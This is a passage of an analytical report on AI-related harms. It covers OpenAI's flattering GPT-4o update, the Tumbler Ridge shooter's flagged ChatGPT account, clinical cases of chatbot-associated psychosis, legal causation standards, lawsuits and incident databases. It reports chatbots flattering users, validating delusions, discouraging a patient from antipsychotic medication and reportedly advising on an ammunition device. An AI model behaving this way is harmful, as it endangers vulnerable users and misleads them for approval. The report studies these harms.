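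OpenAI had also received a different kind of warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails showed that such cases existed, but the company had no way of knowing how common they were, because its investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of distress.

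Some OpenAI employees had been worried for years. In 2020 the company's safety researchers examined Replika, an app built on its technology whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this five years later, after several families had sued, but the debate about Replika took place at the time, and the two companies eventually parted ways.

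OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because anyone could see it in ChatGPT's answers. It is much harder to establish whether the extra flattery harmed anyone. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but most of them used the more flattering HH version for five days at most, and the version before and after it was also sycophantic. Comparing users' mental health during and outside those five days could therefore miss a harm that both versions caused.

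### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June, which became public soon after the killings.

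O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers 16 days after the shooting that an automated system had detected the user's account. According to the letter, human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

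The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. It says management decided not to. Fortune (2026), citing the same investigation, suggests that the employees made the decision themselves.

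The lawsuits blame OpenAI's leaders. According to Michigan Public (2026), a complaint on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose not to. OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account and decided not to call the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement, so the company hasn't confirmed that its leaders overruled its safety staff.

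After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed the account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

OpenAI had probably relaxed its rule on police referrals before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that "several months" earlier the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and had made the criteria more flexible because a dangerous user might never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Global News tried to find out when the criteria had changed but did not report getting a date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

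The date matters because a company that relaxes such a rule can also review the cases it decided under the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Altman he wanted OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. Columbia's investigators similarly had NASA recheck its old launch pictures, which revealed two forgotten foam losses.

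O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

### The lawsuits and inquiries

Families began suing OpenAI in California in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, which accuse executives of putting the company's public image before public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia Premier David Eby said the new cases came about because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

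In July the Government of British Columbia (2026) had announced that it too would pursue OpenAI, partly to help pay for a new school. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 21 September that the province had filed its lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) describes the main allegations that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), that its leaders refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. No court had tested these allegations when the province sued.

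OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases so that they can go ahead in Canada instead. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI argues that police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them. The argument is about where to hold the trial, but it also shows how many other people and institutions might have prevented the shooting.

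The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December. She withheld the conversations about making explosives and other weapons. The logs should show what information the reviewers had in June 2025, which is the best evidence for judging their decision.

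The magazine *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and advised her on how to improve it. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI will have to answer for the help its product gave an attacker as well as for its silence. The first lawsuits allege that GPT-4o in particular played a crucial role. OpenAI had withdrawn the HH version of GPT-4o more than a month before it flagged her account, though its replacement was one of the versions Altman had called sycophantic.

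Official inquiries have moved slowly. Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols by April and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company challenged the order in court in October. The RCMP's investigation was still open in December.

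Even if the province proves that OpenAI's leaders ignored their own staff, it will still have to show that calling the police would have made a difference. That depends on what the police would have found in the summer of 2025, what the law would have let them do about it, and whether the effect would have lasted until February. OpenAI has admitted that it would now refer the account, which suggests that the old rule was too strict but leaves all three questions open.

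### Comparison with the foam strike

The table sets both cases beside Columbia's last flight.

| | Columbia | GPT-4o update | Tumbler Ridge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Film of foam hitting the wing, seen the day after launch | Testers' unease before release | Automated flag and human review, more than seven months before the shooting |
| Category | A maintenance ("turnaround") issue | Largely tone and style | A breach of the rules, which led to a ban |
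| Threshold | A "mandatory need" for pictures | None set; good metrics outweighed judgement | Credible and imminent planning |
| Information nobody obtained | Pictures of the wing | A measurement of sycophancy | What the police might have found |

The GPT-4o decision closely resembles the Columbia decision. Testers noticed the problem in time, but it concerned how the model talked, and the tests that could block a release mostly covered other dangers. At both NASA and OpenAI, the people who were worried had only their own judgement to set against a favourable analysis. Neither organisation obtained the information that could have settled the argument, although both could have. The military could have photographed Columbia, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

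OpenAI's A/B test was in one respect more misleading than NASA's Crater formula. The formula predicted deeper damage from a bigger piece of foam. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and since people like flattery, the model's flattery could raise its score even though it was a fault.

Both organisations were also in a hurry. NASA had its deadline for the space station, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The pressure continued after OpenAI introduced a safer model. In October, Turley told employees that this model was not connecting with users, and he linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

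The case shows some signs of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, yet at least one earlier update had shown it, and the company went back to that update after withdrawing HH. But unlike NASA, which responded to repeated foam losses by describing them in milder terms, OpenAI responded to the complaints by calling sycophancy a safety concern and promising to test for it.

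The Tumbler Ridge case fits less well because nobody at OpenAI seems to have treated the conversations as routine. Reviewers read them, about a dozen people reportedly debated them, and the company banned the user. The weak point was the ban itself, which is the usual penalty for breaking an online service's rules and works reasonably well against spammers. Banning a person who is planning a shooting doesn't remove any weapons they have, and the company can no longer see what they do next unless it finds their new account.

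OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police more closely resembles the "mandatory need" that NASA required before it would request images of Columbia. OpenAI required signs of imminent planning, but the police could have looked for things that a chat log may not contain, such as whether the user had access to guns. A referral that asks the police to investigate should need less evidence than an accusation. But it carries more risk than requesting a photograph, because a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who has done nothing wrong.

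### Where the comparison fails

NASA was watching one vehicle and knew that a large piece of foam had hit one wing. Engineers could test the effect of such a strike by firing foam at a real wing panel, as the investigators later did. OpenAI can similarly test a new version of a model by asking it thousands of questions and counting the flattering answers. It can also withdraw a version in a day, while NASA could not undo Columbia's launch. These options made the GPT-4o mistake easier to avoid and correct than NASA's.

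A company cannot test a person this way, by running the next eight months of a user's life a hundred times to see how often they end in violence. The company also has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them write about violence because they are working on a novel, playing a game, studying a war or feeling angry.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a chatbot has one billion users and that 100 of them will go on to attack someone. A detector catches 99% of these future attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be a remarkable performance for a system that has only people's messages to go on. It flags 99 future attackers and about a million other people. The share of flagged users who are dangerous is

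$$\frac{0.99 \times 100}{0.99 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 999{,}999{,}900} \approx \frac{99}{1{,}000{,}099} \approx 0.01\%$$

or about one in 10,100. A flag from this detector makes a user about 1,000 times as likely to be an attacker as before, but the starting chance was only one in ten million. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to be wrong about only one harmless user in ten million.

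The usual reply is that nobody proposes sending a million names to the police, because a company can have people review the flags and then rank the remaining cases by severity. Suppose, again with invented rates, that reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real attackers. Suppose the company then refers the most serious tenth of the remaining cases, and that this tenth includes two-thirds of the remaining attackers.

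| Stage | Future attackers left | Other people left | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| Human review | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Most serious tenth | 59 | 950 | 1 in 17 |

Many police forces would want a lead with a one in 17 chance of being right. The reviews are also affordable, since a million of them at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 people. But the filtering also removed 40 of the 99 attackers the detector caught. Real reviewers might do worse than the table suggests because they read the same messages as the detector, and convincing fiction could cause both to make the same mistake.

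The reply matters for Tumbler Ridge because human reviewers saw Van Rootselaar's account after the automated system flagged it, and about a dozen employees reportedly discussed it. A company cannot discuss tens of thousands of users that way, so her case was probably among a much smaller number that looked serious. The arithmetic explains why OpenAI could not report everyone its system flagged, but it is a weaker defence of the decision not to report her.

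How weak the warning was depends on how many other accounts reached the same stage and what those users did afterwards. O'Leary's letter gives neither. If OpenAI had debated five such accounts that year, calling the police about all of them would have been a small step. If it had debated 5,000, this one might have stood out only in hindsight. The O-ring chart had a similar gap because it left out the undamaged flights. That omission hid a danger, whereas leaving out harmless accounts makes the warning look clearer than it was.

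### The privacy objection

Reporting more users would also have drawbacks that the table doesn't list. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that with hindsight OpenAI should have reported the account, but opposes making companies report more of what their users write. If the threshold for reporting is too low, innocent people could face police investigations or worse. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle those too, and it would push companies to monitor all of them more closely.

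In the illustrative figures, reviewers would read the private conversations of about a million people, and 950 harmless people would be referred to the police. Whether that is acceptable in return for warnings about 59 attackers depends partly on what the police do with a referral. An armed visit to a harmless person's house is much more serious than a phone call to a parent, and a warning can save lives only if it arrives in time and the police act on it.

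Geist would start with transparency instead. He wants companies to publish their standards for reporting users and yearly totals of what they disclose to governments and the police, and he would judge OpenAI by whether it followed a proper process. But Eby, responding to the same case, told reporters in Victoria that companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and called for a national minimum, according to Global News.

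Publishing how often companies call the police would expose few individuals, but it would not show how many dangerous users the companies miss. A lower threshold for reporting might catch more of them, but it could also lead some users with violent thoughts to stop mentioning them to the chatbot, or to switch to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

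## Individual cases: clinical reports and lawsuits

A single case can show exactly what a chatbot told someone who was losing touch with reality, but seldom whether that person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Doctors have the same difficulty when a patient falls ill after taking a drug, and the questions they ask about drugs partly apply to chatbots. Courts use different tests and have to reach a decision even when doctors cannot.

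### Questions from drug safety

When doctors suspect that a drug caused an illness, they mainly check whether the illness began a plausible interval after the patient took the drug, whether it cleared up when the patient stopped, whether it came back when the patient took the drug again, and whether anything else could explain it. They can score the answers with the Naranjo scale, a 1981 checklist that includes these questions and a few others. The total score rates the drug's role from doubtful to definite.

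Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can prove one. In *Pre‐corticosteroid delusional psychosis and olanzapine‐responsive behavioral dyscontrol*, Sugisaki, Sato and colleagues describe a patient with an autoimmune brain disease whose delusions began before treatment with steroids, which can cause psychosis. They argue that doctors should not blame steroids merely because a psychosis gets worse during the treatment. With chatbots, it is often unclear whether the heavy use or the illness came first. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and may spend the extra hours with a chatbot before anyone notices that they are ill. Their heavy use then looks like the start of the trouble, when it is an early symptom.

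Stopping a chatbot is also harder to interpret than stopping a drug. A drug leaves the body at a fairly predictable rate, but a person who closes a chat window keeps the beliefs they formed there. When patients do recover, doctors have usually also given them antipsychotic drugs and helped them sleep. Nobody could ethically give the chatbot back to see whether the delusions return, so the only evidence on re-exposure comes from patients who resume using it themselves.

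### A patient who relapsed

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but no earlier psychosis. After a long stretch on call without sleep, she started using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

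She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and reassured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him.

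Her delusions cleared up in hospital, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her usual medicines, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after she lost sleep while travelling, her delusions about her brother returned and she spent three more days in hospital.

The timing, the recovery and the relapse all fit the chatbot. They also fit almost everything else that changed.

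| | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Heavy use of GPT-4o | Apparently none | Heavy use again, by then of GPT-5 |
| Stimulant for ADHD | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered off | Taking it again |
| Sleep | Very little | Medicine to help her sleep | Little, because of air travel |
| Antipsychotic drug | None | Taking it | Stopped |

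Stimulants and lack of sleep can each bring on psychosis without chatbot use. The stimulant would score at least as many points as ChatGPT on the Naranjo questions.

Ms. A's relapse is fairly weak evidence against the chatbot. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues think her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. GPT-4o may still have contributed to the first episode, since someone who has been psychotic once may relapse more easily.

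After reading the chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped her first delusions form, but allowed that its role in such illnesses might be more coincidental than causal. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. The logs are evidence that the chatbot contributed to what she believed, and probably to how firmly she believed it. It is unknown whether she would have become psychotic that week without it.

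Occasionally the chain of events is much clearer. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) includes the case of a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and hallucinated after he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly because of a chatbot's advice. Doctors could be confident about what had made him ill because bromide is a known poison, a blood test can detect it, and few people now take it. The remaining question was whether he would have taken it without the chatbot. When a delusion grows out of a conversation, doctors have nothing comparable to measure.

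### What chat logs add

Chat logs record the time and wording of every message, which is far more detail than most doctors have about a patient's exposures. They can also show who introduced an idea. For example, Ms. A first suggested that her brother had left a digital self behind, and ChatGPT then elaborated on it.

Chat logs can make a chatbot look more important than it was. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had had a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, and she arrived at hospital with a slight fever and a fast heartbeat. Doctors investigated her for a physical illness, which the messages could not have confirmed or ruled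 out.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London case in which a man in his thirties took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and needed studying. The transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT begins after he took the drugs. ChatGPT advised him to sleep and to keep his job for the time being, but it also told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment".

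Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him, and in the transcript ChatGPT discourages him from taking it. A chatbot can therefore harm a patient by delaying treatment for an illness it did not cause.

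Even this transcript is incomplete. The man might have asked ChatGPT for flattering answers in a separate conversation that the doctors never saw. Logs also omit drugs, sleep and what friends say, unless the user mentions them. He later put the same prompt into a different model, possibly from another company, and it suggested seeing a doctor. His test shows that a better answer was possible, but there is no way to find out whether he would have listened to it while he was ill.

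### Larger collections of cases

The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). People describing their own experience wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90.

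Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 reports, or 55.1%. About half of those also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. More than half of all reports mentioned social isolation, a sixth mentioned losing a job, and four described a suicide.

The figures that bear most directly on causation are among the least reliable. Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and in 44.9% the raters suspected that the person had become mentally ill for the first time. These figures are weak evidence that chatbots often make healthy people ill, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, and some of the apparently new illness may be old illness that nobody mentioned. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of first-hand reports but only 9% of second-hand ones, while raters suspected a first illness in about 32% of first-hand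 reports and 59% of second-hand ones.

The raters also found first illness hard to judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was only 0.35 for first illness, compared with 0.52 for delusions.

Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm. The collection leaves out heavy users who came to no harm, people whom a chatbot helped, and people who developed the same delusions without one. McBride's letter about thalidomide was in this respect stronger evidence, because he could say what share of the exposed babies had malformations. Morrin and colleagues present their results as an early safety signal and say that these show neither how common the harm is nor what caused it. (Two of the researchers have had OpenAI funding for other work, and another runs the Human Line Project.)

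They also noticed that most of the 86 dated cases began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT the ability to remember earlier conversations. The dates are consistent with those changes doing harm. But more people were using chatbots by then, and a form that opened in August 2025 would tend to attract recent cases whatever the cause.

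News coverage produces a very different collection. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles about 36 cases, found through Google News. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 described a suicide. These are counts of articles, so a death reported by several newspapers is included more than once. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, and only one relied on police or medical records.

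Editors are more likely to run a story about a teenager who died than about a man who lost his job, while a support group mostly hears from survivors and their families. Suicide therefore appears in 57% of the classified news articles and 2% of the support group's reports, and neither percentage measures the risk to a chatbot user.

Adding such collections together would not solve the problem. The 35 "cases" that Abesadze and colleagues analyse include reviews and opinion pieces as well as individual patients, and one of the 35 is Chung and colleagues' entire review. Treating the total as a number of patients would therefore count some articles as patients and could count some patients twice.

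### People who were already becoming ill

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychosis often search the internet about their delusional experiences, and that they can use a chatbot instead of a search engine. On this reading, the person uses the chatbot because they are already ill. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse.

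In at least one published case, the illness clearly began before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. According to Abesadze and colleagues' summary, the chatbot agreed with his fears about medication and encouraged him not to take it. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and he got more support from other people. The chatbot may well have prolonged his illness.

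Hospital records suggest that chatbots more often amplify existing symptoms than bring on new ones. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of one American medical centre and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases and as a catalyst, bringing on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three.

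This is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because all the patients came from mental health care records and 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few could have counted as previously healthy. It was also the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28, compared with three of 17 patients who had used chatbots only for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The researchers relied on clinicians' notes and did not have the chat logs.

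Under either reading, an individual patient would look much the same, with delusions and a long chatbot conversation about them. The readings differ on how the number and length of psychotic illnesses would change if chatbots disappeared. That is a question about populations, so it can't be answered from one patient's case, however detailed.

### How courts treat causation

A court has to rule even when the cause of an injury is uncertain. In an American civil case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%.

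Courts usually apply a counterfactual test, asking whether the injury would have happened "but for" that conduct. This test gives a strange result when two causes would each have been enough. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either could have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. Courts then ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss.

Many of the cases against OpenAI are in California, which uses the term "substantial factor" more widely. Under its standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. In most cases, though, conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the but-for test. Much then depends on how the plaintiff defines the harm. A chatbot that encouraged a delusion might have been a substantial factor in a patient's refusal of treatment even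 if the patient would have become psychotic anyway.

Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts have often treated it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. The exceptions vary by state.

Lawsuits over toxic substances also require proof of general causation, and it is not yet clear how strictly courts will apply that requirement to chatbots. Jurors may not need an epidemiologist to explain how a chatbot's instructions for doing something dangerous could lead to harm, because they know from ordinary life that people act on instructions, but they have no similar experience to help them judge whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

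Some plaintiffs argue partly by ruling out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents people suing AI companies, announced a case over the suicide of Mathias Habib, who was 15. The organisation describes him as healthy, with no history of mental-health problems, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father blames three months of conversations with ChatGPT. Ruling out other causes strengthens such a case only if there is independent reason to think that a chatbot could have this effect. The argument also assumes that the family and the police knew about anything else that was troubling him.

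### From relative risk to one person

Where good population studies exist, lawyers can try to turn them into a probability for one plaintiff. Suppose that an illness strikes 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people a year and 12 in every 100,000 exposed people. The relative risk, *RR*, is 1.2. Two of the 12 cases among exposed people are extra, so the exposure accounts for 2/12 of them, or 17%. In general the share is

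$$\frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed people, if the base rate is 10 | Extra cases | Share due to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

A relative risk above 2 puts the share above 50%, which looks like the legal standard of "more likely than not". In 1995 a federal appeals court used this reasoning in a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and looked for evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

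If courts apply the rule strictly, a small difference in relative risk can decide every case. At a relative risk of 1.9, no plaintiff could win on the statistics alone, even though the product had caused 47% of the cases, while at 2.1 every plaintiff could, including the 48% who would have fallen ill anyway. A chatbot that slightly raised the risk of a common illness could therefore harm thousands of people, none of whom could prove it with statistics alone.

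The formula gives the share of a group's cases attributable to the exposure. Using it as the probability that the exposure caused one person's illness requires several assumptions. The relative risk must reflect cause and effect, which it would not if people used chatbots because they were already unwell. The plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study in product use and vulnerability. If the plaintiff's chat log or medical history differs from theirs, the group average no longer applies.

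Another assumption is that exposure only adds cases and never brings forward an illness that would have occurred anyway. If a chatbot triggered a psychosis in March that would otherwise have started in November, a year-end count would show no extra case, even though the chatbot had caused eight months of illness.

The formula also assumes that the exposure protects nobody, which is especially doubtful for chatbots because some lonely people may benefit from them. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would have become ill without a chatbot, and that the chatbot keeps four of them well but makes six other people ill. The total is then 12 cases, for a relative risk of 1.2. The formula attributes 17% of these cases to the chatbot, but the chatbot actually caused half of them.

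None of the case collections can be used to calculate a relative risk, because none includes a comparable group of people who did not use chatbots. For now, plaintiffs therefore have to rely mainly on transcripts, medical histories and expert opinion.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge ruled that a chatbot app can count as a product, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. As a result, someone injured by a defective app may not have to prove that its maker was careless. They still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, and the ruling came too early to decide that.

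No jury decided the lawsuit against Google and Character.AI linked to a teenager's suicide. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the two sides agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

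Litigation nevertheless contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company sought bankruptcy protection in October while it looked for a buyer. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that legal costs were high, that investors worried about the lawsuits, and that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. He also cited its struggle to make a profit. The bankruptcy is evidence that such claims carry financial risk, but it is little help in judging whether they were true.

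The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Tech Justice Law filed the Habib case in San Francisco in October, along with two others on behalf of people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. It expected all three to join a coordinated proceeding there called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are separate and in federal court.

### Suing without an injured plaintiff

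On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests its models. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

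Such claims avoid part of the causation problem. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a company made a misleading statement that mattered to consumers. In a claim about OpenAI's testing, the evidence would be the company's public statements and internal records, and the state would not need to establish why a particular teenager became ill. If the state wins, a court can order changes or impose penalties, often for each violation.

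Causation becomes an issue again if a state seeks compensation for people's injuries, or argues that a practice was unfair because it did serious harm. Many states define unfairness partly by whether a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury. Depending on the state, it may be able to show this for users in general without proving any one person's case, but it would still need evidence that the product can cause the injury.

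The average that OpenAI cites in its defence can easily mislead. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The average would still be under 15 minutes if 2% of them spent five hours a day and the rest spent nine minutes. That 2% might face almost all of the risk, if there is any.

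The states have a recent success to follow. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, to end a trial over children's safety. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) and the Associated Press differ on the amount, which the latter puts at $18 billion. Nearly every state took part. Meta has also settled with individuals. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports a settlement with a person who claimed that Instagram had harmed their mental health, reached after jury selection had begun in Los Angeles.

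Scientists had not agreed by then on how much social media harms teenagers, or which teenagers it harms. In 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, although it recognised that some uses could harm some young people. The settlement did not resolve that disagreement. A company may pay because it fears a jury, wants to end bad publicity or expects to lose on a deception claim, and the sum depends on those risks as well as on any harm.

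Settlements can even make it harder to determine whether an AI product caused harm. The terms of the families' settlements with Character.AI are secret, and without a trial, experts were not cross-examined in public about whether the app had contributed to the deaths. The shuttle commissions, by contrast, published their findings on the O-rings and the foam, so outside engineers could check their reasoning.

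## Incident databases and company usage data

Estimating how often AI harms people requires a count of harms and a measure of how much people use AI. Public databases currently list harms without the amount of use behind them. AI companies know how much people use their products, but they rarely find out what happened to those people afterwards.

### How the databases collect entries

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which depends on reports from the public, mostly news stories. Editors choose which reports to accept and group those about the same event into one incident. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. A year later, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reported more than 1,600 entries in *Move Fast and Mend Things*.

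The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor scrapes news about AI from around the world and uses language models to sort and summarise the stories. It classes events that have done harm as incidents and events that only might as hazards. Rowe and colleagues give its total as over 17,000 incidents. The monitor is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database because software can process more news than volunteers can, so the difference in size doesn't indicate how much harm has occurred.

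Both collections depend heavily on what journalists cover, which favours dramatic cases over minor ones. The entries also mix different kinds of problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of an entry about New Orleans police using facial-recognition software that the city had banned. The harm came from the decision to use the software, and the entry contains little information about how often the software makes mistakes. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that these databases often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents, partly because companies and governments contribute little to them.

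Incidents are easiest to count when each has a date, a place and a victim, which diffuse harms lack. The AI Incident Database records a Google self-driving car's 2016 collision with a bus as one incident. In the OECD monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* also records a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients as one incident, though 54,000 is the number of people studied, not the number harmed. Instead of counting the study, one could count every patient whose notes mention possible harm, or only the patients who would have been healthier without a chatbot, a number nobody knows.

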